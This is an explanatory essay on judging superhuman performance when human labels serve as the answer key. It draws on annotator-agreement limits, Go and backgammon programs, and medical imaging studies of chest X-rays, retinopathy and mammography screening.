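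Both assumptions held. On shapes, for example, a worker's chance of being right rose from 54.2% to 58.6% when another worker was right. On the shape pictures that the majority got wrong, the stronger machine was right 89.5% of the time and the weaker one 57.9%. On the colour pictures that the majority got wrong, both machines were always right. The stronger machine exceeded both human limits once there were more than four annotators for colours and more than six for shapes. The weaker colour machine was only slightly better than the workers, and the method could not clearly distinguish it from them.

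Xu and colleagues then applied the method to language models from 2015 to 2020, using published scores. On SNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, the approximate limit on the average annotator's score was 0.879 and the proven limit was 0.904. The best model listed scored 0.919. On SST-2, which asks whether a text is positive or negative, the proven limit was 0.960 and the best model scored 0.971. On a version with five grades of sentiment, the best model scored 0.591, well below the approximate human limit of 0.660.

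They also calculated how confident a tester could be, given the number of test items. For the best SNLI model the confidence was above 0.99, and for the best SST-2 model it was between 0.47 and 0.62, depending on the method. SNLI has 10,000 test items and SST-2 has 1,821, which explains much of the difference.

The high confidence figure for SNLI relies on the approximate human limit. With the proven limit, the same formula gives only about 0.7. But the formula uses a deliberately cautious inequality that ignores how little scores above 90% vary between samples. The number of items is therefore probably a smaller weakness than the two assumptions, which these confidence figures take for granted.

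### When the certificate is wrong

The second assumption is the riskier one. Suppose the key comes from one of the three annotators in the worked example, so it is wrong on 10 of every 100 items. A machine is wrong on 12, including nine where it gives the same wrong answer as the key. It loses marks only on the three items where it alone is wrong and the one where the key alone is wrong, so it scores 96%, which is above both human limits. The method therefore certifies the machine as better than the annotators, although its true accuracy is 88% and theirs is 90%. A perfect machine would score 90% against the same key and would not be certified.

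A score above the human one should make the tester suspicious. In *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022) estimate the best score any classifier could achieve given the uncertainty in the labels. They suggest using this estimate to detect systems fitted too closely to a particular test. If the annotator's mistakes are random, a system without access to the test answers should not score above 90% on average, so a score of 96% suggests that the answers have leaked. If the mistakes are systematic, the machine may have learned to reproduce them.

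Pooling the labels protects well against independent mistakes. The majority label from three such annotators is wrong on only 2.8% of items, so shared errors can add at most 2.8 points to a machine's score. The machine with a true accuracy of 88% could then score at most 90.8%, which is just above the approximate limit and below the proven one.

Pooling doesn't help if most annotators make the same mistake. In the test with 30 trap questions, two people agree on about 86% of the items, which puts the human limit at about 0.925. The machine that predicts the majority answer scores 100%, well above that limit, but it is right on only 70% of the questions, while the average person is right on 82%. The first assumption holds in this example, but the second fails because the machine repeats every mistake in the key.

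Training on labels from the same annotators makes such a failure more likely, because a system learns their habitual errors, though not their random slips. It is also more likely if a few people write most of the data, because a system can learn their individual habits. Declerck and colleagues describe models that do surprisingly well on tests like SNLI when shown only the second sentence of each pair. The people who wrote the sentences tended to use certain words, often negations, when writing contradictions.

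The experiments on colours and shapes do not settle whether this happens in practice. Those machines learned from other computer-generated pictures, and the workers labelled only the test pictures, so the machines could not learn the workers' habits. The SNLI models, however, learned from labels collected by the same project as the test labels. The second assumption may still hold for them, but the experiments tested it only where it was most likely to hold.

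Xu and colleagues recommend getting true answers for a small sample of items to check the assumptions. This is sensible, but the sample may have to be fairly large. If the key is 97.2% accurate, 1,000 checked items will contain only about 28 of its mistakes. The tester can't save effort by checking only the items where the machine and the key disagree, because that would miss every error they share.

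### Other measures that rely on agreement

Testers can compare a machine with each annotator separately instead of grading it against a pooled key. *Discrepancy Ratio* (Daks, Lovchinsky and colleagues, 2020) judges a model by how much it disagrees with human annotators, taking into account how much they disagree with one another. The paper reports that its models for two medical imaging tasks did better than the best human experts in the data. *Learn2Agree* (2021) uses a related ratio, dividing the model's average agreement with the annotators by their average agreement with one another. It measures agreement with Cohen's kappa, which discounts matches that would occur by chance, and takes a ratio above 1 to mean that the model is better than the average annotator.

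A ratio of this kind can identify machines that Xu and colleagues' method misses. In the worked example, the machine with a true accuracy of 92% matches each annotator on 83.6% of the items, and the annotators match each other on 82%, so the ratio based on simple agreement is above 1. But the machine that falls into every trap also passes, because it matches the average person on 88% of the questions, while two people match each other on about 86%. A high ratio shows that a machine is close to the centre of human opinion, which is evidence of accuracy only if people don't tend to make the same mistakes.

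If testers assume that raters' mistakes are independent, they can estimate a machine's accuracy instead of only setting a limit on it. Lehner (2015), in *Estimating the Accuracy of Automated Classification Systems Using Only Expert Ratings*, first works out the raters' accuracy from how often they agree. In the worked example, independent raters who agree on 82% of yes-or-no questions must be 90% accurate, provided they do better than chance. Lehner then uses the raters' choices to calculate the probability that each possible answer is true, and estimates the machine's accuracy from those probabilities. In one set of simulations, three raters were each right 60% of the time on questions with five options, and the method correctly estimated that a machine was about 90% accurate.

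When Lehner simulated questions of varying difficulty and made some mistakes more common than others, the method usually underestimated good machines. With raters who were right only 40% of the time, it estimated the accuracy of a machine at about 60% when the true figure was 90%. Underestimating is harmless if the goal is to avoid false claims of superhuman performance. But the simulations drew the machine's mistakes separately from the raters', so they did not include a machine that had learned the raters' habits.

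All of these methods need several people to label the same items, which can be a poor use of money for other purposes. Dorner and Hardt prove in *Don't Label Twice* that a tester with a fixed budget who only wants to know which of two yes-or-no classifiers is better should get one label each for as many items as possible. Such a test can rank two machines, but it doesn't measure how much people agree with each other, so these methods can't use it to compare either machine with people.

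Recent language models can also resemble human annotators without training on their labels for the task. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, gave 13 models and three doctoral students (the authors themselves) the same written instructions for labelling texts from 14 political science studies. The newer models agreed with the students about as often as the students agreed with one another. If everyone's mistakes were independent, this would suggest that the models and the students were about equally accurate. But a less accurate model that shared some of the students' mistakes could agree with them just as often.

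The models disagreed with one another most on the texts that also divided the students, so the difficulty may have a common source. Nakamura and colleagues attribute it mainly to ambiguity in the texts and instructions. When they clarified one set of instructions, people agreed more with one another and with the models. They argue that researchers should not automatically prefer the human label when a person and a model disagree. If a text allows two readings, neither the person nor the model has made a mistake. Xu and colleagues assume that each item has one right answer, so their limits do not apply to such a text.

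## What happened in Go when human moves were the answer key?

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing stones on a 19 by 19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Researchers have often tested Go programs by move prediction, in which the program sees a position from a recorded game and is right if it picks the move the human player chose next. This makes the human moves the answer key. A perfect player would lose marks on this test, because some of the human moves are mistakes and because only the move that was played counts as correct, even when others are equally good.

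The same programs can also play whole games, where the rules determine the winner and nobody has to judge individual moves. This makes Go useful for checking how closely a program's agreement with human players tracks its playing strength.

### When better prediction meant better play

While Go programs were weak, predicting human moves and playing well went together. In *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Maddison, Huang and colleagues (2015) trained a neural network on 27.4 million positions from an online Go server and tested it on 2 million positions from other games. It picked the human's move 55% of the time. The paper's summary calls the games professional, but its description of the data says the players varied in rank. One of the authors, a strong amateur ranked 6 dan, tried the same task and was right 52% of the time, give or take 5.8 points. If that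 margin is a standard error, like the others reported beside it, the author attempted only about 75 positions. The claim that the network equalled a 6-dan player is therefore rough.

Networks of different sizes also played against GnuGo, an older program:

| Network | Human moves predicted | Games won against GnuGo |
|---|---|---|
| 3 layers, small | 37.5% | 3.4% |
| 3 layers, larger | 48.0% | 61.8% |
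| 6 layers | 51.2% | 84.4% |
| 12 layers | 55.2% | 97.2% |

An imitator's strength also depended on whom it imitated. The network received each player's rank as an input, so the researchers could set it to imitate weaker or stronger players. Against a fixed opponent, it won 49% of its games when imitating a 1-dan player and 68% when imitating a 9-dan player.

The 12-layer network predicted moves about as well as a 6-dan player, but even at this stage it did not play as well as one. It won only 11% of its games against Pachi, a program that simulates 100,000 continuations before each move. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) gives Pachi's rank at that setting as amateur 2 dan. A likely reason for the gap is that one blunder can lose a whole game but counts as only one wrong answer on a prediction test.

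The 2016 paper introduced AlphaGo, built by Google's AI company DeepMind. Its developers began with a network that predicted 57.0% of human moves. They then trained a copy further by having it play earlier versions of itself, making moves from won games more likely and moves from lost games less likely. Without looking ahead, the retrained copy won more than 80% of its games against the original and 85% against Pachi, another Go program. Google's blog post *AlphaGo* says the goal was to beat the best players, "not just mimic them".

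Human moves were still useful to AlphaGo. The full program looks ahead before it moves, and it uses a network to select which moves are worth examining. The network trained to imitate human moves worked better for this than the stronger network retrained to win. Silver and colleagues suppose this is because people choose a varied set of promising moves, whereas training to win concentrates on a single best one.

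### The self-taught network

The two tests gave clearly conflicting results for AlphaGo Zero, which learned without any human games. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues started with a network with random settings and gave the program only the rules. For each position, the network gives every possible move a probability and estimates who will win. A search then uses the network to explore 1,600 continuations and usually finds a stronger move than the network's first choice. The program plays against itself this way, and training then brings the network's probabilities closer to the search's choices and its forecasts closer to the actual winners. The improved network makes the next round of searching stronger, and the cycle repeats.

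For comparison, the researchers trained a network of the same design on human games from an online server. They tested the networks on a separate collection of professional games. They trained the self-taught network in two sizes, one with 20 blocks of layers for three days and one with 40 blocks for 40 days.

| Network | Professional moves predicted | Error in predicting the winner |
|---|---|---|
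| Trained on human games, 20 blocks | 54.3% | 0.207 |
| Self-taught, 20 blocks | 49.0% | 0.177 |
| Self-taught, 40 blocks | 51.3% | 0.180 |

The self-taught player was beating the human-trained network in games within 24 hours of starting training, even though the human-trained network looks like the best Go player if you see only the first column of figures. After three days of training, the self-taught player won all 100 games against AlphaGo Lee, the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

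The famous 100–0 result is weaker evidence than the match against the human-trained player, because AlphaGo Zero's network also had a better design than AlphaGo Lee's. Silver and colleagues found that the design made a large difference even when the training games were identical. In the match against the human-trained player, the two networks had the same design and differed in how they learned.

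The prediction test used only the network's first choice, while both players in the match also searched ahead, so some of the self-taught player's advantage may have come from better forecasts of who was winning, which guide the search. The 40-block version of AlphaGo Zero was much stronger with search, rated 5,185 on the researchers' scale compared with 3,055 without it. But 3,055 is still close to the 3,144 of the first AlphaGo, which used search and had beaten the European champion. A network that disagreed with professionals on almost half of their moves could therefore play very well on its first choices alone.

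### Changing the key from moves to winners

The last column of the table comes from a different test on the same professional games. At each position, the network forecast who would win, and the researchers compared the forecast with the result. A perfect forecast has an error of 0, and a network that called every position even would have an error of 0.25. On this test the self-taught networks did better. (A sentence in the manuscript states that the human-trained network was better at predicting outcomes, but the manuscript's own figures show the opposite.)

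The ranking of the networks reversed when the answer key changed from the move a professional chose to the result of the game. Human fallibility alone doesn't explain the reversal. The human-trained network had also learned to forecast from the results of amateur games, and its developers had given forecasting a hundredth of the usual weight in training to stop the network from memorising results.

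Forecasting the results of human games is also not a pure test of strength. A perfect player would know who wins from the current position under perfect play, but professionals don't play perfectly. If the perfect player predicted that result with full confidence, its error would equal the share of positions in which the side that should have won lost. Early in a game between well-matched people, that share could easily be more than a quarter, and the perfect player would then forecast worse than a network that called every position even. The larger of the two self-taught networks played better but forecast very slightly worse.

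### What the mismatched moves do not show

The 20-block self-taught network chose a different move from the professional's in about 51% of positions from professional games. Its own games show that it was a strong player overall, but not that its move was better in most of these positions. In some, the two moves must have been equally good, and in others the professional's was probably better.

During training, AlphaGo Zero departed from human play in both good and bad ways. After 10 hours, the corner sequence it played most often included a weak move, and a test against human moves would have been right to penalise it. The program also learned surprisingly late about ladders, long chains of threatened captures that human beginners learn early. After 47 hours, it most often played a corner sequence that is common among professionals. Later, when it was much stronger, it came to prefer a variation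 that was new to professional play, and the same test would have penalised that too.

The prediction score adds all these cases together. Separating them would require judging each position individually, either by asking a stronger player or by playing out many games from both moves. Human players can't easily make that judgment once the program is better than they are. As with the earlier answer keys, a program that copied the professionals' habits, including their bad ones, would have scored higher.

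### Move 37

The most admired mismatch with human play came in March 2016, in the second game of AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol. *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* (2016), a blog post written during the match, reports that the commentator Michael Redmond, a professional player, first took AlphaGo's 37th move for a transmission error. Google put the chance that a human would play it at 1 in 10,000. Redmond told the American Go E-Journal the next day that one of the programmers had looked up this figure in AlphaGo's files, so it is an estimate by a network trained to imitate human players rather than a count from human games.

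Ten years later, DeepMind co-founder Hassabis (2026) still described move 37 as decisive in *From games to biology and beyond*. People who followed the game at the time were less sure. Redmond thought Lee had a good chance until the middle game, and *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* cites an expert commentary in which Lee was ahead for several stretches after move 37. AlphaGo's evaluation reportedly showed it steadily ahead in the later part of the game. The post asks who, apart from AlphaGo, could now check the commentators' opinions. An AlphaGo researcher told the University of Toronto that it is generally difficult in Go to decide which moves are decisive.

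Rarity is a poor measure of a move's quality, since most moves that people almost never play are bad. The same 1-in-10,000 estimate applied to Lee's 78th move in the fourth game, which led to his only win of the match. In the fifth game, AlphaGo made an early move that looked like a mistake but could have been a creative new idea, according to *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (Hassabis, 2016).

Results are better evidence because they reflect the bad moves as well as the brilliant ones. The 4–1 match score was still fairly weak evidence by itself, because a player has about a 19% chance of winning at least four games out of five against an equally good opponent. Silver and colleagues report that a later version, AlphaGo Master, played 60 online games against the strongest professionals in January 2017 and won every one. Between equal players, the chance of that is about one in a billion billion.

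### Backgammon and chess endgames

Backgammon had gone through a similar change more than 20 years earlier. Gerald Tesauro of IBM described it in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (1995). His first successful program, Neurogammon, learned from positions in which a human expert had chosen the best move. The next, TD-Gammon, learned by playing against itself. After each move, it adjusted its previous estimate of the chances of winning towards its new one. At the end of the game, it adjusted its final estimate towards the actual result.

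With no built-in knowledge of strategy, TD-Gammon became about as strong as Neurogammon. When Tesauro also gave it the hand-designed descriptions of the board that Neurogammon used, it became much stronger. The two programs then had similar information about each position, so the expert's labels seem to have been a large part of what held Neurogammon back. A later version of TD-Gammon played 40 games against Bill Robertie, a former world champion, and lost by one point.

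TD-Gammon also played certain opening rolls differently from most experts. They favoured "slotting", which leaves a piece exposed in the hope of building a strong point on the next turn. TD-Gammon instead split its two rearmost pieces. After experts analysed the alternatives, tournament players largely switched to the program's move. An answer key made from expert openings a few years earlier would have marked that move as a mistake.

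In Go and backgammon, the evidence that experts were wrong about a particular move comes from other fallible players, human or machine. The evidence can be stronger in chess endgames, because when only a few pieces remain, a computer can work out the correct result of every possible position. It starts with all the checkmates and works backwards. A position is won if some move leads to a position already known to be lost for the opponent, and lost if every move leads to a position already known to be won for the opponent. The computer applies these two rules repeatedly until it can classify no more positions, and the remaining positions are draws.

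Ken Thompson, a computer scientist at Bell Labs, published results of this kind in *Retrograde Analysis of Certain Endgames* (1986), including one for king and two bishops against king and knight. Since the middle of the nineteenth century, chess writers had thought that the side with the knight could generally draw by reaching a particular defensive position. Thompson's computation showed that the bishops generally win, though capturing the knight or giving checkmate can take up to 66 moves. A program with perfect knowledge of this endgame would therefore have lost marks if it had been graded against the textbooks.

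(A player in a real game may not get the benefit. The usual rules let a player claim a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. Even an exhaustive computation gives the right answers only for the version of the rules that the programmer used.)

Nobody can do the same for the full game of Go, which has about 10<sup>170</sup> possible positions, so the best available evidence is who beats whom.

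### What a record of wins can establish

Wins in Go can measure improvement beyond the human level, unlike scores against a human answer key. The rules decide who wins each game, so a player that has passed every human can still improve and win more. But once it beats all its opponents every time, further improvement doesn't change the score.

The 100–0 result is good evidence that AlphaGo Lee's chance of winning each game was below roughly 3%, because with a 3% chance it would have lost all 100 games only about 5% of the time. But the result doesn't distinguish a 2% chance from one in a million. Testers can get round this by making the games harder. The original AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other programs, so Silver and colleagues gave some of those programs four free moves at the start. AlphaGo then won between 77% and 99% of its games, depending on the opponent, which made differences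 visible again.

The usual way to combine many results is the Elo rating, which gives each player a number. If one player's rating is d points higher than another's, the chance that the higher-rated player wins is

P = 1/(1 + 10<sup>−d/400</sup>)

AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating of 5,185, compared with 4,858 for AlphaGo Master. With that 327-point lead, it would be expected to win about 87% of their games. In a separate match with longer thinking times, it won 89 out of 100.

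The formula uses only the differences between ratings, so adding 1,000 points to every player's rating wouldn't change its predictions. A rating therefore doesn't show how far a player is from perfect play, nor does it show how a program compares with people unless people are among the opponents. For this reason, Silver and colleagues included the games against Lee Sedol and the European champion Fan Hui in their calculation. They warned that AlphaGo's ratings would otherwise have been unrealistically high because its versions had mostly played one another. The claim that AlphaGo Zero is superhuman rests on a similar link to human players, because Zero beat Master, which beat the best professionals.

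The chain depends on the assumption that a single number can describe a player's strength. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A should usually beat C. This works well for ordinary opponents, but *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes an exception. The researchers trained a program solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although human amateurs can easily beat the attacking program.

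The attacker's main method is to let KataGo build a ring of stones around some of the attacker's stones, then surround the ring. KataGo greatly overestimates how safe the ring is and does not defend it in time. The method also worked against other strong programs, and a skilled human player could learn it and win without a computer's help.

The weakness has proved difficult to repair. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences: training a program on hand-made examples of the attack, training it repeatedly against new attackers, and replacing the usual kind of network with a different one. Some stopped the known attacks, but none withstood attackers newly trained to beat it, and most of the successful new attacks were again variations on the ring.

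Despite these defeats, programs like KataGo are much better than people at beating opponents who play normally. Their long record of wins is good evidence of that, but poor evidence of how they do against opponents who play in ways that hardly ever occur in the record. Move prediction would probably not have revealed the weakness either, because people seldom build such rings in their own games.

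### When the program writes the key

Since programs became stronger than professionals, researchers have also used them to grade human moves. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analyzed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. For each move, the study compared a Go program's estimate of the chance of winning after that move with the program's estimate after the move it would have chosen.

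By this measure, professionals began to make significantly better decisions after superhuman programs appeared. They also played more moves that nobody had played before in the same situation, and these new moves became more closely associated with good decisions. Unlike move prediction, this method does not penalize a human move that differs from the program's but is just as good in the program's estimation, and it penalizes a small inaccuracy less than a blunder.

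The program's estimates are still an answer key, and nobody knows how accurate they are. They deserve more trust than a professional's opinion because programs of this kind beat professionals, but a player who found a better move than the program's could be marked down for it. The improvement after 2016 is also hard to interpret because professionals now study with these programs. Some of the rise in their marks presumably reflects better Go, and some may reflect habits they share with the program used to grade them.

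## What happens in medical imaging when doctors' readings are the reference?

In Go, the rules settle who won as soon as the game ends. Nothing comparable happens when a radiologist reads a scan. A biopsy may settle the matter a week later, a tumour may appear a year later, or nobody may ever find out. The possible answer keys, which medical researchers call reference standards, therefore differ in what they could reveal about software that reads scans better than doctors do:

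| Reference | What it can reveal | What it leaves hidden |
|---|---|---|
| One doctor's reading | Only what that doctor saw | All of that doctor's mistakes |
| Majority of several doctors | Slips that only a minority made | Mistakes that most of them made |
| Panel that discusses its disagreements | Signs that one member noticed and could point out | Signs that no member could see |
| Biopsy | What the tissue is, whatever the scan looked like | Disease in people who had no biopsy |
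| Follow-up | Disease that surfaces later, whoever missed it | Disease that never surfaces |
| Patient's report | Trouble that doctors' grading scales miss | Whether the cause is on the scan |

Single readings, majority votes and panels share a weakness because the readers work from the same image as the software. If an image contains a sign of disease that people can't see, the reference will miss it no matter how many readers there are or how long they discuss the image.

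### X-rays that divide radiologists

Elangovan and colleagues recommend splitting results by how much the doctors who set the answer key agreed. They did this with CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays from Stanford Health Care. Five radiologists set the key for 500 X-rays by majority vote on each condition, and three others provided the human baseline. The researchers asked three general-purpose AI models from 2025, including Google's Gemini 3, the same questions.

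These are the results for cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart:

| Agreement behind the key | X-rays | F1, Gemini 3 | F1, radiologists | Measured score, Gemini 3 | Measured score, radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 142 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 63% | 66% |
| 4 of 5 | 196 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 72% | 79% |
| 5 of 5 | 162 | 0.35 | 0.70 | 91% | 98% |
| All X-rays | 500 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 75% | 81% |

On F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms, the radiologists were only 0.02 ahead of Gemini 3 overall, but 0.35 ahead where all five had agreed on the answer. Anyone who saw only the overall F1 would probably have concluded that Gemini 3 recognises an enlarged heart about as well as a radiologist.

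That conclusion would have been wrong, but the 0.35 exaggerates the difference. Only about six of the 162 unanimous X-rays showed an enlarged heart. The published rates imply that Gemini 3 found four of the six and raised about 13 false alarms on the other 156. F1 gives no credit for correctly clearing a healthy patient, so 13 false alarms lower it sharply when there are only six cases to find. On the measured score, the radiologists were seven points ahead on the unanimous X-rays and six points ahead overall, so their advantage was already visible in the full set.

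Support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, give a clearer example. All five radiologists agreed on 345 of the X-rays, nearly half of which showed a device. On these X-rays, the other radiologists scored 98% and Gemini 3 scored 72%. On the 50 X-rays where the vote was three to two, the radiologists scored 67% and Gemini 3 scored 62%. The radiologists' lead shrank from 26 points to five, and the model was slightly ahead on F1.

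Errors in the answer key shrink the measured difference between two performers. By the formula for independent mistakes, if the key is right 60% of the time on yes-or-no questions, a 20-point difference in true accuracy is measured as four points, whichever performer is better. On these X-rays, the errors made the radiologists' lead look smaller than it was, and they would have done the same to a machine's lead.

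Gemini 3 looked better than the radiologists on one condition, oedema, or fluid in the lungs. It matched the key on 75% of the 76 X-rays with a three-to-two vote, while the radiologists averaged 60%. But the majority had answered "no" on about 64% of these X-rays, so a program that always answered "no" would also have beaten the radiologists. Gemini 3 answered "yes" on only about 16 of them. It may have read the difficult images better, or answering "no" so often may have happened to match the key, and a tester can't tell which with a key this uncertain.

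### What a panel finds by talking

Doctors who have voted for the wrong answer sometimes change their minds after discussing it. Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, measured how much difference this makes for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes. Three retina specialists graded photographs of the back of the eye on a five-step scale, from no disease to the most severe. They first worked alone, then discussed every disagreement until they reached a consensus, which is a form of adjudication.

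The panel finally graded 210 of the 1,813 usable photographs as moderate or worse. Working alone, the specialists had each found between 74% and 82% of these, and a majority vote of the three would have identified 88%. Of the 25 photographs missed by majority vote, 22 had a majority grade of no disease.

Suppose the panel's discussion got every grade right and a system reproduces those grades exactly. A tester who graded this system against the three specialists' earlier majority vote would record 25 false alarms and 10 missed cases. On the five-step scale, the system would match the vote on 94% of the photographs, which is the highest score a fully correct system could get against that vote.

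The panel often corrected mistakes about small details. Three general ophthalmologists had also graded the photographs, and one of the retina specialists reviewed the 193 cases in which their majority grade differed from the panel's. In 69 of them, the ophthalmologists had missed microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the blood vessels. Another 39 involved artefacts, such as marks from dust on the lens that resemble disease. Several readers can easily make the same mistake in such cases, so a vote won't necessarily remove it.

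Krause and colleagues also compared an older program with an improved one that used sharper images and more training data. They measured AUC, the chance that a program gives a higher score to a randomly chosen diseased eye than to a randomly chosen healthy one. For moderate or worse disease, the AUC rose from 0.952 to 0.986 against the specialists' vote and from 0.942 to 0.986 against the panel's consensus. For mild or worse disease, sharper images alone appeared to add only about 0.01 against the vote, but they raised the AUC from 0.952 to 0.984 against the consensus. Sharper images probably helped the program detect microaneurysms that the specialists had overlooked when they voted, so scoring against the vote counted some of the improvement as error.

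However, the program had an advantage on this second test. Its developers had tuned it on 3,737 other photographs that retina specialists had graded by the same procedure, so it may have partly learned where such panels draw the boundaries between grades. The specialists also found the official definitions ambiguous in places and agreed on more precise definitions as they talked. Some of the difference between the vote and the consensus therefore comes from changed definitions rather than corrected mistakes.

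Different panels seem to give much the same grades. In *Remote Tool-based Adjudication for Grading Diabetic Retinopathy*, four panels that discussed cases online agreed with a panel that met in person, with kappa values between 0.92 and 0.96. This makes adjudicated grades reproducible, but all the panels looked at the same photographs.

The improved program flagged 97% of the photographs that the panel had graded moderate or worse, far more than any individual doctor did. It also flagged 123 of the other 1,603 photographs, or 7.7%, while the individual doctors flagged at most 2.5% of them. Krause and colleagues judged the program about level with the doctors and attributed its extra high grades to a deliberately sensitive setting. That is probably right for most of the 123, but if a few showed early damage that no specialist could recognise, the panel's grades would never reveal it. Another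 kind of examination might, and the researchers suggest adding optical coherence tomography, a scan that shows the retina in cross-section, to the reference for swelling at the centre of the retina, which ordinary photographs show only indirectly.

### The same mammograms with a different key

German breast screening shows how much an assessment of AI can change when confirmed cancers replace doctors' opinions as the reference. Two radiologists read each woman's mammograms (breast X-rays), and a larger group discusses any that either finds suspicious. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) followed 461,818 women at 12 sites. For 201,079 of them, both radiologists worked without AI, while a commercial AI program analysed the same images without showing them its results.

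Elangovan and colleagues reused the results for these 201,079 women, with the doctors' final opinion as the answer key. The program matched that opinion for 56% of the women, and the human score was 97%, but neither figure is a good measure of skill. There was no independent doctor to test, so the researchers produced the human score by picking at random from the labels that made up the key. Where the two radiologists agreed, as they did for 185,245 women, the human score was bound to be 100%.

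The program's 56% has a different problem. The program tags examinations it classifies as clearly normal, raises an alarm about the most suspicious 1.5% or so, and leaves the rest to the radiologists without classifying them. For 47% of these women, the program did not tag the examination as normal. The published figures are consistent with Elangovan and colleagues having counted all of these as claims that something was wrong.

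Biopsies or surgery confirmed cancer in 1,202 of the women. The program had tagged only 25 of them as normal while clearing 107,164 healthy women, so it did well at setting aside healthy women. This doesn't make it better than the radiologists, because the 1,202 cancers are the ones the radiologists found, and they couldn't have missed any when measured against this reference.

For the other 260,739 women, at least one of the two radiologists used the program. If a radiologist read an examination as unsuspicious but the program rated it highly suspicious, an alert prompted the radiologist to look again. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and accepted 1,077. They called back 541 of the women for further tests, and 204 had cancer. If the radiologists' first readings had been the reference, all 204 of those alerts would have counted as false alarms.

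Eisemann and colleagues, some of whom work for the company that makes the program, write that these cancers would otherwise have been missed, but the second radiologist might have caught some of them. Overall, screening found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.7 without it, after adjustment for differences between the groups. The adjustment matters because the radiologists chose when to use the program, and some preferred to use it for examinations already tagged as normal.

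### Cancers that appear after a clear screening

A cancer found a year after a clear mammogram gives researchers evidence that no second opinion could. In January 2020, Scott Mayer McKinney of Google Health and colleagues used later diagnoses to compare a program with doctors in *International evaluation of an AI system for breast cancer screening*. The program reduced false alarms by 5.7 percentage points in American data and 1.2 points in British data, and missed cancers by 9.4 and 2.7 points, according to HealthDay's *AI System Outperforms Radiologists in Breast Cancer Prediction* (2020). This was an early and influential claim that a machine had surpassed experts on a medical task, and the reference was not the experts' own readings. But the program analysed only old images, so nobody had examined the women whom it alone flagged.

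A randomised trial avoids much of this difficulty, because both groups contain similar women and the researchers can count the cancers diagnosed in each. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports results from Sweden's MASAI trial, which randomised 105,934 women to either standard reading by two radiologists or reading supported by AI. The AI program assigned each examination to one or two radiologists and marked suspicious areas for them.

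The trial's main measure was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next one is due, or within two years of a woman's last screening. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without. That is 12% lower with AI support, but the uncertainty ranges from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial therefore met its aim of showing that AI support was not appreciably worse, but it did not establish that AI support prevents interval cancers.

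Sensitivity, the share of all known cancers that screening caught, was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without it. Specificity, the share of healthy women correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups. According to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, radiologists also had 44% less reading to do. This is some of the best evidence that AI improves the reading of medical images, but it applies only to radiologists working with a program, because the trial had no group in which the program read alone.

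### Scans that doctors had read as normal

Interval cancers also let researchers check whether the earlier images showed signs of cancer. Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, had radiologists re-examine the mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. Even though they were now looking for cancer, the radiologists saw no sign of it in 82 cases. They classed the other 37 as potentially missed. An adjudicated panel could correct the reference for those 37 at most. In the other 82, the cancer had either not yet left a trace on the image or left one that people can't recognise.

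Programs do seem to respond to something in many such images. In a Norwegian study, *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, about 45% of interval cancers had received the program's highest risk score at the earlier screening. But the program may have given a high score because of a harmless spot elsewhere in the breast. In *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021) therefore had two radiologists check whether a program had marked the right place on the earlier mammograms of 429 women.

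The Norwegian study also compared two versions of the program. The newer version gave the highest score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, the figure went from 45.0% to 44.5%. A test that used only the cancers found at screening would have shown substantial progress, even though the program had not improved on the cancers that radiologists had not found. Many of those cancers may not have been visible to anyone.

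Doctors usually discover pancreatic cancer too late to cure it. *Next-generation AI for visually occult pancreatic cancer detection in a low-prevalence setting* (2026) describes REDMOD, a program that measures the texture of the pancreas on CT scans. According to BMJ Group, the study's publisher, the researchers collected scans from 219 patients whom radiologists had considered free of the disease but who later developed it. They trained the program on scans from 156 of these patients and tested it on scans from the other 63. The test also included 430 people who had not developed the cancer up to three years later.

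REDMOD flagged 46 of the 63 scans (73%), typically about 16 months before the diagnosis. Radiologists who reread the scans for the study caught 39%. For scans taken more than two years before the diagnosis, REDMOD flagged 68% and the radiologists caught 23%.

If the original readings had been the reference, none of the 63 scans would have counted as cancer. All 46 of REDMOD's correct detections would have been counted as false alarms, and a program that never flagged anything would have scored perfectly on these patients. Using the radiologists' second look instead would have labeled fewer than half of the scans as cancer, so only the later diagnoses could confirm that all 46 detections were correct.

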